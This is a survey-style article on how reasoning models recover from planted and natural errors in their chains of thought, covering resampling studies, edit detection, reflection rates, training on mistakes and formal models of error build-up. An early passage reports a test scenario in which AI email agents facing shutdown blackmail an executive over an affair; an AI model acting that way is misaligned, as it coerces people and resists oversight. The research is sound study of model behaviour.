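Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether foreign text has less influence than text a model could have produced itself. Their method, resampling, makes the model write the replacement. To insert a sentence expressing doubt, for example, they

1. cut the trace at the point where the sentence should go,
2. have the model write a batch of possible next sentences from there,
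3. keep the ones whose meaning is close to the intended one, as judged by a numerical measure of sentence similarity, and
4. let the model continue from a kept sentence and record its decision.

To measure a sentence's effect, the researchers sampled many continuations from the same point and compared how often the model reached each outcome with and without the sentence. They compared resampled sentences with three off-policy kinds: those written by hand, those from other models, and those that the same model wrote in a different context.

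The main tests involved decisions rather than arithmetic. In one scenario, an AI system that handles a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and will shut the system down that afternoon. Some models respond by blackmailing him. The inserted sentences contained doubts, ethical concerns, thoughts about consequences or alternatives, pauses, or questions about the plan. The effects of off-policy sentences on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing clustered near zero. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour.

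This is what the objection predicts, since a model that disregards foreign sentences may also disregard foreign errors. Same-model sentences had little effect even though they were in the model's own style, so style alone does not explain the difference. Fitting the context seems to matter more. The researchers also had an AI agent choose sentences using the probabilities the model assigned to them, and these too were less effective than resampled ones.

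Differences in the sentences' content may explain part of the gap. A typical handwritten sentence, "But wait, is this really the right approach?", would fit almost any plan. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", referred to a particular idea the model had just proposed. Specific criticism might change a decision more than general criticism, whoever writes it.

The pattern also weakens in mathematics. The researchers labelled the text immediately after each inserted sentence by whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it or changed direction. The table shows how often the model ignored the sentence.

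| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

On MATH problems, the model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often, although resampled sentences had a slightly larger average effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Most error-injection studies use mathematics, so the near-zero effects in the blackmail scenario don't directly apply to them. Inserted sentences such as "But is that ethical?" also weren't errors, because they made no false statement that a model could check and reject.

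Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to a natural mistake. The researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter R1-distilled model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose the hinted option at least 10 percentage points more often. For each, they took a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the trace's opening sentences, in increasing numbers, into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations each time.

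The more sentences they moved, the more often the model chose the wrong option. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible, and the model did not correct itself immediately even though nothing in its prompt now favoured the wrong answer. The moved reasoning was wrong, but the same model had written it and each sentence was plausible enough to pass. By contrast, the R1-distilled model of the same size recovered from nearly all of von Recum's single wrong steps in mathematics. The comparison is loose, because the questions differ and the researchers deliberately chose traces that had ended in the wrong answer. Still, it suggests that a model may do little to correct a slanted argument that contains no conspicuous false step. The model also questioned itself less when given the hint, with the word "Wait" appearing 30% less often in hinted traces.

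### Can models tell that someone has edited their reasoning?

If foreign text in its reasoning stood out to a model, the model might be able to report it. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* on four open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam collection) and the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

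The researchers altered half of the traces, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They inserted an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest, deleted the second half of the trace, replaced it with another model's trace, or paraphrased it. In one condition, the model received the complete trace and judged whether anyone had modified it. In another, it continued from the first half and made this judgment at the end. The researchers warned the model in the prompt that someone might have made changes. In early tests without a warning, the model detected changes no better than chance.

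Even with the warning, accuracy was generally only modestly above 50%, and often not significantly so. Many models failed to notice that half of their reasoning was missing. The models were no better at spotting changes to their own traces than to other models' traces, so they do not seem to have special knowledge of what their own reasoning looks like.

When the researchers told the models that there had been a change and asked where it was, the models' success depended on the type of edit. On MMLU-Pro, they found the rainforest sentence in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but found a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few per cent. Some successes relied on subtle clues, such as when Kimi K2.5 identified a paraphrased step because it lacked the phrase "This means", which the analyses of all the other answer options used.

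The team also replaced the rainforest sentence with one that was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the previous step. Detection accuracy fell well below 50%. A model that always answered "not modified" would score 50%, so some other problem, such as answers in the wrong format, probably contributed. But the result suggests that models rarely detect a planted sentence that is relevant to the problem.

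These findings weaken one version of the objection, that models recover because they suspect someone has tampered with their reasoning. An ordinary wrong step is on topic, and models that don't notice when half a trace is missing are unlikely to suspect tampering because of one altered sum.

These findings are much weaker evidence against the version in which the model finds the text improbable. GPT-OSS-20B's attention changed after an edit whether or not the model then mentioned anything, and the models in *Thought Branches* often ignored foreign sentences without comment. One of von Recum's models paused to check a correct step that another model had written. A model can therefore react to unusual text without being able to say that someone else wrote it. None of the detection study's edits introduced a wrong step. A model that noticed a false sum might well correct it and reasonably report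 that nobody had modified its reasoning, since it could have made the mistake itself.

### Where models' own mistakes begin

A more direct approach is to study the mistakes that models make on their own. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed traces that the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model wrote for AMC and AIME competition problems. They split each trace into segments at its blank lines, had Gemini 3 Pro judge whether each segment was valid, and had people check its judgements. They define a failure as beginning where an invalid segment follows a valid one.

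More than 85% of failures began in the first 30% of the trace, and 43.5% of the failed traces contained exactly one invalid segment. After the mistake, the model usually kept reasoning coherently from a false premise. Failed traces were much longer than successful ones.

This extra length makes the mistakes appear to come earlier. A mistake at segment 30 is 30% of the way through a trace of 100 segments but only 15% of the way through one that has grown to 200. The researchers also counted a segment as invalid only if its error prevented a right answer, so the figures show where these fatal mistakes begin but not how many others the model repaired. Even so, experiments that inject errors evenly along the trace put many of those errors at positions where fatal natural mistakes seem to be rare.

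The researchers also measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favours one. For a token $x_t$ that follows the text $x_{<t}$, the entropy is

$$H(x_t) = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid x_{<t}) \log P(v \mid x_{<t})$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Entropy, averaged over the tokens of each segment, rose sharply where failures began. So the model tended to go wrong where it was undecided between continuations. Experimenters usually choose where to plant an error by its position in the trace or by looking for a number, without regard to entropy. A planted 38 often lands where the model was nearly certain of 36, which is probably where an error is easiest to reject.

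Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the failures were avoidable. They sampled new continuations from the last valid segment before the mistake. In more than 20% of the failed traces, at least one continuation reached the right answer, but in the rest none did, even though the mistake was no longer in the text.

In von Recum's study, the same model recovered far more often from planted wrong steps. But every model there had already solved the problems, whereas the failed traces come from problems that this model often gets wrong. Much of the gap between planted and natural mistakes could therefore come from problem difficulty rather than how foreign the error looks. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* left the model's own mistake in place and also found low recovery, but it used different problems and a different model.

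If failures start at uncertain moments, intervening there should help. The team built a method that detects entropy spikes at the start of a segment. It then tries three short continuations, two of which begin with "Wait," or "Let me reconsider:", and keeps the one with the lowest entropy. The method raised the model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 36.2% to 45.0%. But it also cuts off hesitation late in a trace, and in tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, removing that rule lowered accuracy more than removing any of the three continuations. So the gain is only partial evidence that the uncertain moments are what matter.

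### How often does reflection fix a wrong answer?

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep checking it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this checking in eight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 3,427 traces per model on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked each line that gave a candidate final answer, and human checkers judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. The researchers call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection.

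More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and the share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. That share is out of all reflections, many of which follow an answer that is already right, so it isn't the rate at which models correct their wrong answers. For example, a model that correctly answers 27 to the bakery problem and then checks it three times adds three reflections with nothing to correct.

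The more useful figure is the chance that the next candidate is right when the current one is wrong. The researchers fine-tuned two conventional models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on reasoning traces and reported a chance between 3.6% and 5.9%. Adding more examples of successful correction to the training data did not raise it.

A trace can contain several reflections, so the chance of eventual correction is higher than for any single reflection. The researchers trained a small model to detect the first candidate answer and used it to stop Qwen3-8B's thinking there. Average accuracy over the five sets fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The model was therefore wrong on 19.1% of problems when stopped early, and further thinking corrected a net 3.8 percentage points, or about a fifth of those errors. The estimate is rough, because the detector can stop the model too early or too late. Across the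 eight models, reflection after the first answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

Both ways of counting suggest that models correct their own wrong answers much less often than they recover from a planted wrong step. Phan's uncorrupted runs point in the same direction. But reflection in this study begins only once the model has written a candidate answer, so if a model writes 38, notices, and changes it to 36 before going on to 27, the correction doesn't count. Injected errors usually come in the middle of a solution, where this kind of repair happens. The study therefore gives good evidence that models rarely abandon a wrong conclusion, but little about how often they catch a slip on the way to one. The low correction rate also fits with the poor recovery that Yang and colleagues found when they started models from complete wrong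 solutions.

### Errors that do come from outside

One reply to the objection is that many errors in a model's input come from outside the model, such as wrong tool outputs, false statements in retrieved documents and mistaken notes from other agents (AI systems working on the same task). The model might not have written these itself, so off-policy text is the right test. People also edit reasoning on purpose. Napa and colleagues mention prefilling a model with reasoning from a stronger one and removing steps that might lead to unsafe outputs. Anyone who does this needs to know how the model responds to altered text.

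The reply defends the method well, but it means the results measure how well a model resists bad input, not how well it corrects itself. Injected errors are also an imperfect match for bad input. Most of the experiments plant the error in the model's own reasoning, while tool outputs and documents arrive in separate messages, though Tsui's results suggest that this difference matters mainly for models without a thinking phase. Models may also trust a tool's result more than a step in a draft, as when the models in Cui's study accepted tampered totals and shortened their own reasoning.

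The biggest difference is whether the model can check the figure. A model can recalculate a wrong sum in a word problem, but a wrong price from a database or a wrong date from a document may not contradict anything the model can see, as in Kwon's notes without the item prices. If the bakery's stock system reports 38 rolls and the question doesn't mention the trays, a model that subtracts 9 and answers 29 has reasoned correctly.

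## Where does the ability to recover come from, and can it be taught?

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, usually comes last. DeepSeek's researchers reported that reflection on earlier steps emerged during reinforcement learning, but later experiments found signs of reflection in models that had only gone through pre-training. Several teams have since tried to teach recovery directly by training models on mistakes.

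### Recovery after pre-training alone

OLMo-2 is a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints, copies of the models saved at intervals during pre-training. For *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at the company Essential AI tested 40 of these checkpoints, from models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They used six sets of questions: GSM8K, a cleaned-up version called GSM8K-Platinum, BIG-Bench Hard, the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, and two sets that ask for the input or the output of a short program.

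For most of the sets, DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o inserted small errors into a correct solution so that it led to a wrong answer. The researchers gave a checkpoint the question and the corrupted solution, followed by "Wait," and let it continue from there. In the bakery problem, the corrupted solution would arrive at 29.

Accuracy rose with pre-training compute, which the team estimated as $6nt$ for a model with $n$ parameters and $t$ training tokens. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of compute averaged 0.76, ranging from 0.70 on one of the programming sets to 0.84 on both versions of GSM8K. But more pre-training also makes a model better at solving problems without help, so checkpoints that ignored the corrupted solution and started again from the question would produce the same kind of correlation. The score doesn't correct for this.

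To separate explicit repair from silent recovery, the team had DeepSeek-V3 judge whether each continuation recognised and addressed a mistake, and counted every other right answer as "implicit reflection". Compared with human labels, DeepSeek-V3's positive judgements were right 95% to 100% of the time, but it missed 24% to 39% of the explicit reflections. The implicit category therefore includes some explicit repairs, as well as lucky guesses and problems that the checkpoint solved again. Even so, on both versions of GSM8K the share of problems solved with explicit reflection rose with compute (a correlation of 0.86), while the share solved implicitly barely changed. On TriviaQA, where a model either knows a fact or doesn't, both shares increased.

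The team also varied the prompt on GSM8K-Platinum. Later checkpoints recovered more often even without "Wait,", and the checkpoints recovered most often when the text continued "Wait, I made a mistake". The plain "Wait," gave results in between, which fitted a simple formula:

$$a_{\text{Wait}} = e \cdot a_{\text{told}} + (1 - e) \cdot a_{\text{none}}$$

Here $e$ is the share of continuations with explicit reflection after "Wait,", $a_{\text{told}}$ is the accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and $a_{\text{none}}$ is the implicit accuracy with no added words. Suppose a checkpoint questions 40% of the corrupted solutions, and its accuracy is 70% after "Wait, I made a mistake" and 20% with nothing added. The formula predicts 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%. So when a checkpoint questioned the solution, it did about as well as it did after "Wait, I made a mistake", and further pre-training made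 it question solutions more often.

The 0.76 correlation applies only to errors that other models wrote. In a separate test, the researchers gave each checkpoint its own failed solutions, using only questions that every checkpoint of that size had got wrong. The correlation between accuracy and compute averaged about 0.36 in this test and was 0.09 on TriviaQA. The rate of explicit reflection still rose clearly with compute on every set, so later checkpoints more often produced text identifying a mistake but were not much better at correcting it. Selecting only these questions makes the test very hard. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it left 68 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, and a checkpoint that cannot solve a problem gains little from detecting that its answer is wrong.

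### Teaching correction with planted mistakes

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach correction by supervised fine-tuning, which takes much less computation than reinforcement learning. They took the idea from work on self-driving cars. A steering system trained only on good driving gets no examples of returning to the middle of a lane. One team solved this by shifting the camera's position at random during training and teaching the system to steer back.

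Wu's team did the same with written reasoning. They took a correct solution and replaced one step with three. In a solution to 1234 × 5678, for example, the step "Add 9872 + 86380 to get 96252" became:

1. "Add 9872 + 86380 to get 106252", the planted mistake,
2. "Ah! I made a mistake",
3. "Add 9872 + 86380 to get 96252", the original step.

Fine-tuning normally makes every token of an example more likely. The researchers left the planted mistake out of the training loss, a technique called loss masking, so the model was not trained to write the wrong sum. It could still read the mistake, and it learned to produce the admission and correction that follow. Of the training solutions, 80% were entirely correct and 20% contained one to four planted mistakes at random positions.

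They trained two versions of each of three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, one with planted mistakes and one without. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudokus, in which each move fills a cell that has only one possible digit. They added Sudoku because a move is easier to check than to find, whereas checking a calculation takes about as much work as doing it.

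Training on planted mistakes raised accuracy by less than five points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it raised accuracy by roughly ten points for the Qwen and Llama models and not at all for Gemma. To see why the gains were so small, the researchers cut solutions off right after a mistake and let the models continue. Some mistakes were planted, and others were made naturally by the version trained only on correct solutions. The table shows how often the models trained on planted mistakes then wrote the admission.

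| Model and task | After a planted mistake | After a natural mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |

Models sometimes admitted a mistake without correcting it. In multiplication, Qwen corrected 99% of planted mistakes but only 40% of natural ones. In 38% of the natural cases, it wrote "Ah! I made a mistake" and then failed to give the right step. It often repeated the same wrong result, but Wu and colleagues give two accounts of how often. In one passage, Qwen repeated the original mistake in 25% of its failed corrections, which would be 15% of all natural cases. In another, models that admitted a mistake without correcting it almost always repeated it.

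### Why the training did not carry over

Wu's team had tried to rule out an obvious explanation, that the planted mistakes were unlike real ones. They modelled six kinds of multiplication error on mistakes they had seen models make, such as adding a carry where none belonged. They then took 100 real mistakes from each model and generated 10,000 planted ones at the point where each occurred. The planted mistakes included the exact real one in 95% to 99% of cases. For Qwen, the real mistake made up more than 15% of the planted ones at 70% of the points.

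They therefore attribute the failure to where the mistakes occur. This extends to training data the objection that planted text is foreign to the model. The program could plant 106252 where the model would have been sure of 96252, but a model that makes this mistake itself is likely to repeat it when it adds the numbers again.

Some of the corrections may also have failed because the problems were too hard, since a sum that one version of a model gets wrong is probably hard for the other version too. This is a weak explanation for Sudoku, where checking a move requires only a look at the surrounding cells and Qwen still questioned just 8% of the natural mistakes. Wu and colleagues also say their results help explain the success of reinforcement learning, but they compared only the two supervised versions, so their experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have done better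 on these tasks.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between admitting an error and correcting it in a larger model. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write answers that begin off topic, admit this and then answer properly. They masked the off-topic part and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures of these examples and normal answers. They then used steering to push the model off topic. The more correction examples the model trained on, the more often it tried again, but its success rate did not rise. The steering continued during the new attempts, which may have limited their quality.

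### What models learn from wrong examples

Supervised training may mainly teach a model what a solution looks like. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on wrong solutions that contained no corrections. To make the errors realistic, they sorted 601 of the model's wrong solutions from a trial run by hand into six types, which covered 93.5% of them. A program then introduced errors of these types into GSM8K solutions and recalculated everything that followed, so that each error reached the answer. The table shows their example, a problem whose correct solution is 6 × 2 = 12 and then 12 × 3/2 = 18.

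| Type of error | Altered step |
|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 6 × 2 = 10.41722 |
| Number from nowhere | 8 × 2 = 16 |
| Wrong operation | 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 |
| Right number in the wrong place | 2 × 3/2 = 3 |
| Added step | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 |
| Forgotten step | 12 × 3 = 36 |

The researchers varied the type of error, its position, the share of corrupted solutions, and whether the reasoning, the answer or both were wrong. Including the uncorrupted set, this made 361 versions of the training data. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts was right. After supervised training alone, accuracy was 43.6% with correct solutions and 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. They then applied reinforcement learning to each model, using the original GSM8K problems and rewarding right answers. Accuracy returned to about 60% at every level of corruption, and the worst model finished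 less than two points below the one first trained on correct solutions.

Reinforcement learning without supervised training reached only 35.0%. It reached 69.3% after supervised training on just eight three-line examples, even though the sums in them were wrong, such as 655 + 115 = 26. The researchers conclude that supervised training teaches the form of a solution and reinforcement learning then finds reasoning that works.

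They put errors in the training examples but did not plant any when testing the model. The experiment shows that a model can overcome errors in its training examples, which is different from recovering from a wrong step while solving a problem. It also suggests an explanation for Wu's result, which is that the models may have learned where to put an admission of error and how to word it without learning how to find the right step. But the experiment used only one small model and one set of easy problems, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

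### Reinforcement learning from a wrong start

If rewarding right answers can teach a model to reason, it might also teach the model to recover from a wrong step it starts with. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* because an early mistake usually spreads to the final answer. They used Qwen3-4B and 500 competition problems. For the corrupted problems, they prefilled the start of the solution with one wrong step, which contained either a calculation error, such as a flipped sign, or a reasoning error, such as a misapplied rule. The model earned +1 for a right final answer and −1 otherwise.

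A test of the result used 100 other problems, each with a wrong first step written by GPT-4o-mini. One step gives the interior angle of a regular polygon as $180n/(n-2)$ degrees instead of $180(n-2)/n$. The table compares the five models' accuracy.

| Reinforcement learning on | Ordinary problems | After a wrong first step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 31% | 20% |
| Ordinary problems only | 41% | 19% |
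| Calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
| Reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
| Both kinds of error | 41% | 24% |

Amjith and colleagues call the rise from 19% to 24% substantial in their summary, but later concede that the error bars overlap too much for strong conclusions. With 100 problems, each score has a standard error of about four points. The comparison also depends on the measure. If the two sets of problems were about equally hard, the original model kept 65% of its accuracy after a wrong step, compared with 46% for the model trained on ordinary problems and 59% for the model trained on both kinds of error. Training on errors may therefore have only reduced a weakness that reinforcement learning introduced.

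Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, found a clearer effect by starting from the model's own failures. They wanted to make use of problems that a model nearly always solves. This kind of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem, so it learns little when they all succeed. If the chance of success is $p$, the rewards vary by

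$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

which is 0.22 at a success rate of 95% and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at a rate of 50%. The team had the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model attempt each of 7,500 mathematics problems 128 times, and picked 2,147 problems that it had failed between one and seven times. For each, they took one failed attempt and cut it at the point from which the model succeeded about half the time. Training then started from these beginnings.

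Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems gave 40.7%. Training on an equal number of new, harder problems gave 44.0%, but the two methods had opposite effects on recovery. The researchers tested recovery by having each model continue from the first 30% of one of its own wrong solutions, and separately from the first 30% of a right one.

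| Training | From the question | After a wrong beginning | After a right beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Same problems, from the question | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| New, harder problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Same problems, from failed beginnings | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

The model trained on harder problems became better at solving problems but worse at leaving a wrong path. Rewarding right answers was therefore not enough to teach recovery here, and training had to start from points where the model was already going wrong. However, the last column shows that the model trained on failed beginnings gained less from a good start, probably because it had become more likely to abandon earlier text, whether right or wrong.

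### Learning from failures without reinforcement learning

Kim's method combines a model's own errors with reinforcement learning, so it can't show which of the two matters. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a model's own errors in ordinary supervised training. They had R1-distilled models attempt 3,000 hard mathematics problems eight times each, cut each failed attempt in half, and generated five new continuations from the cut. They trained the model only on the continuations that reached the right answer, masking the failed first half. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same number of solutions that had been right from the beginning.

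Both kinds of training helped, but training on recoveries helped more on all seven benchmarks at both model sizes, by 0.3 to 3.3 percentage points. On the 2025 AIME problems, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 30.0% to 34.7% with correct solutions and to 37.5% with recoveries. When the number of training examples increased from 8,000 to 10,000, the copy trained on correct solutions fell from 35.3% to 30.0%, while training on recoveries continued to help on most benchmarks.

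These are scores on ordinary problems, and Chen's team did not measure recovery from a known error. They point to the model's wording, which included "I was wrong" 88 times, compared with 60 for the other copy. Such phrases are weak evidence of better correction, since the Llama model trained on Claude's examples made fresh attempts more often but did not succeed more often. The training set of recoveries is also harder, because recoveries can only come from problems the model failed at least once, while right solutions come mostly from problems it finds easier. Part of the gain may therefore come from practising on harder problems.

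### Must the errors be the model's own?

Wu's and Kim's results support the view that a model learns to correct its own mistakes only by training on them. Chen's results also fit this view and suggest that reinforcement learning isn't essential. Amjith's study doesn't test this view, because its tests used errors written by other models.

In contrast, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), in a part on learning from mistakes, reports that planted mistakes helped. Models that trained on grade-school-style math problems with planted mistakes, each immediately followed by its correction, became more accurate than models that trained on correct solutions. They rarely made mistakes of their own, even when the training data contained many. The researchers did not need to mask the mistakes. But they added them during pre-training, which they concluded was necessary, whereas Wu's team added them during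 fine-tuning. Their problems also left out difficult arithmetic and tested only whether the model chose the right logical steps. The timing or the kind of problem could explain the different outcomes, so Wu's failure may not apply to every use of planted mistakes.

At first sight, the R1-distilled models are a second counterexample. They learned by imitating R1, so the mistakes and corrections in their training data were R1's. Yet they recovered from most of the wrong steps von Recum's group planted, and the one Jia and Mu tested followed few errors. Tsui also reduced the blind spot of Llama 3.1 8B by training it on reasoning traces with frequent self-correction.

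All of those tests used errors that the tested model had not made. When Phan's team planted no errors, the R1-distilled models rarely corrected their own wrong conclusions. Wu's fine-tuned Qwen model shows a similar gap between planted and natural mistakes in multiplication. Training a model on mistakes it didn't make may teach it to correct only mistakes of that kind, which would explain why both sides can cite successes.

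The view would be weakened if a model trained only on errors it did not make corrected its own errors as often as a model trained on its own. Both models would need the same number of examples and problems of the same difficulty. Kim's experiment could have tested this by adding a group of models that started from another model's failed attempts, but none of these studies ran such a test.

Two other experiments show that training on a model's own errors may not be enough to teach recovery. Both involve distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's predictions. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), the student attempted problems it could not yet solve, and the teacher predicted each next token of the student's text. After a wrong step, the teacher's predictions were based on text containing the mistake, so they could reinforce it. The student came to match the teacher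 more closely, but its accuracy on new problems fell.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) gave the teacher the correct solution and had it write corrections that continued from an error. The researchers then trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the corrections that a checker confirmed. The models became better at predicting such corrections, but when they continued from an error themselves, they reached the right answer less often than models trained by ordinary distillation. A teacher that already has the solution may write corrections that the student would never find by itself, whereas Chen's models trained on continuations they had written without seeing the answer. The experiment was a small pilot, with 25 held-out questions for one model and 20 for the other.

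## What do recovery rates say about errors building up in long chains?

If a model makes a mistake in a share $e$ of its steps and never repairs one, a chain of $n$ steps is free of mistakes with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

A model with a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step has only a 13% chance of finishing 200 steps without one. Yet reasoning models do well with very long chains. In Kang and colleagues' study of reflection, Qwen3-8B averaged about 15,000 tokens per trace and solved 85% of the problems. Either its error rate per step is far below 1%, or it repairs many of its mistakes. Recovery rates seem to measure how much repair contributes, but a forecast for long chains also needs several assumptions, and the evidence contradicts most of them.

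### The case for pessimism

In a 2023 post, the AI researcher Yann LeCun applied this argument to single tokens and concluded that such models were "doomed". Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, gave a more careful version. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. Accuracy fell towards zero as the problems grew, and GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. The researchers also compared the models' intermediate values with the correct ones. Most errors were inherited, meaning that the model had calculated correctly from wrong inputs rather than wrongly from correct ones.

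Their proof treats a solution as one operation that a model applies repeatedly to its own last result. Each application goes wrong with probability $\epsilon$. After a wrong result, the next application returns to the right value with probability at most $c$. The chance of a right result then tends towards at most

$$\frac{c}{c+\epsilon}$$

as the chain grows. Dziri and colleagues argue that $c$ should be much smaller than $\epsilon$, because it is only the chance of reaching the right value by luck from a wrong input. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 0.0001, for example, the limit is 1%.

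The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on $c$ being tiny, which is a reasonable assumption if each step uses only the previous result. Someone who knows only that the baker had 38 rolls and sold 9 can't work out that 27 remain. But a language model also has the question as input, so it can multiply 3 by 12 again, and its chance of repairing the error may be much higher than luck alone would give.

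### Adding repair

Call a chain sound if its current line of reasoning contains no unrepaired error. At each step, a sound chain becomes unsound with probability $e$, and an unsound chain becomes sound again with probability $r$. The share of chains that are sound after $n$ steps is

$$P(n) = (1-e)\,P(n-1) + r\,\big(1-P(n-1)\big)$$

where the first term counts the chains that stayed sound and the second counts those that the model repaired. The share stops changing when breaks and repairs balance, at $r/(e+r)$. Every step shrinks the distance from this level by a factor of $1-e-r$. Since all chains start sound, the solution is

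$$P(n) = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

Without repair, this reduces to $(1-e)^n$. With any constant repair rate above zero, the share levels off instead of falling to zero. The level depends only on the ratio of $r$ to $e$, so keeping 90% of long chains sound requires a repair rate nine times the error rate. Dziri and colleagues' bound is the same formula with $c$ in place of $r$, so the disagreement is only over how large that term is.

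A sound chain can contain mistakes that the model later corrected, and researchers differ on how to score such chains. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a process reward model, which scores reasoning step by step. Their main analysis treats reasoning as wrong from its first error onward, which sets $r$ to zero by definition. They apply this rule only to reasoning without self-correction and describe an extension to backtracking.

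In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead built a reward model on the two states above, with separate break and repair probabilities for every step. Fixing the repair probability at zero worsened results by 0.8 to 3.3 percentage points in all four of their tests, which included locating errors and choosing among finished solutions. This is modest evidence that repairs matter in real traces. It doesn't show how often they happen, because the reward model scores steps that another model has already written.

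### From a recovery rate to a repair rate

An experimenter who plants an error measures $R$, the share of traces that still reach the right answer. If the model has $m$ steps left and repairs the error with the same probability $r$ at each one, it misses every chance with probability $(1-r)^m$. So

$$R = 1-(1-r)^m \quad\text{and}\quad r = 1-(1-R)^{1/m}$$

The table applies this to some invented recovery rates, with an assumed error rate of 1% per step. The figures are illustrations, not measurements.

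| Recovery rate $R$ | Steps left $m$ | Repair rate $r$ per step | Chains sound at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 0 | 13% |
| 10% | 50 | 0.002 | 25% |
| 90% | 200 | 0.011 | 54% |
| 90% | 50 | 0.045 | 82% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.206 | 95% |

The same 90% recovery rate gives anything from 54% to 95%, depending on how many steps the model had left to recover. We therefore can't infer much about long chains from a recovery rate without knowing the number of remaining steps. That number also depends on whether a step is a sentence, a line or a paragraph.

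The conversion leaves out new mistakes the model makes after repairing the planted one. If the 90% in the fourth row is a raw recovery rate, some of the failures come from these mistakes, and accounting for them raises $r$ from 0.045 to 0.094 and the share of sound chains from 82% to 90%. If the 90% is a ratio to the clean control, accounting for them lowers $r$ to 0.039 and the share of sound chains to 80%. The conversion is therefore a fair approximation for the ratio but a poor one for the raw rate.

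### Does the chance of repair stay constant?

We can check whether later errors do more harm, as they should if the repair rate is constant, because they leave fewer chances for repair. With $r$ at 0.045, a model would recover from 98% of errors at step 10 of a 100-step chain, 90% at step 50 and 37% at step 90.

Most of the evidence suggests that early errors are more harmful than late ones, whereas a wrong first step should be the least harmful if the repair rate is constant. Von Recum's group and Jia and Mu found that early errors did more harm, while Zhang and colleagues found the reverse in short solutions. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 40% when a reasoning model's first step was wrong. Part of that fall may reflect difficulty, because a model is more likely to start badly on a problem it can't solve.

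One explanation is that repair becomes harder as a model builds on its error. In Yee and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 recovered much less often when the wrong value appeared twice. The two-state model cannot account for this effect, because in it a chain is equally unsound whether a wrong number has been used once or ten times. It also does not predict that several planted errors should do more harm than one, as they did for most of the AI models von Recum and colleagues tested.

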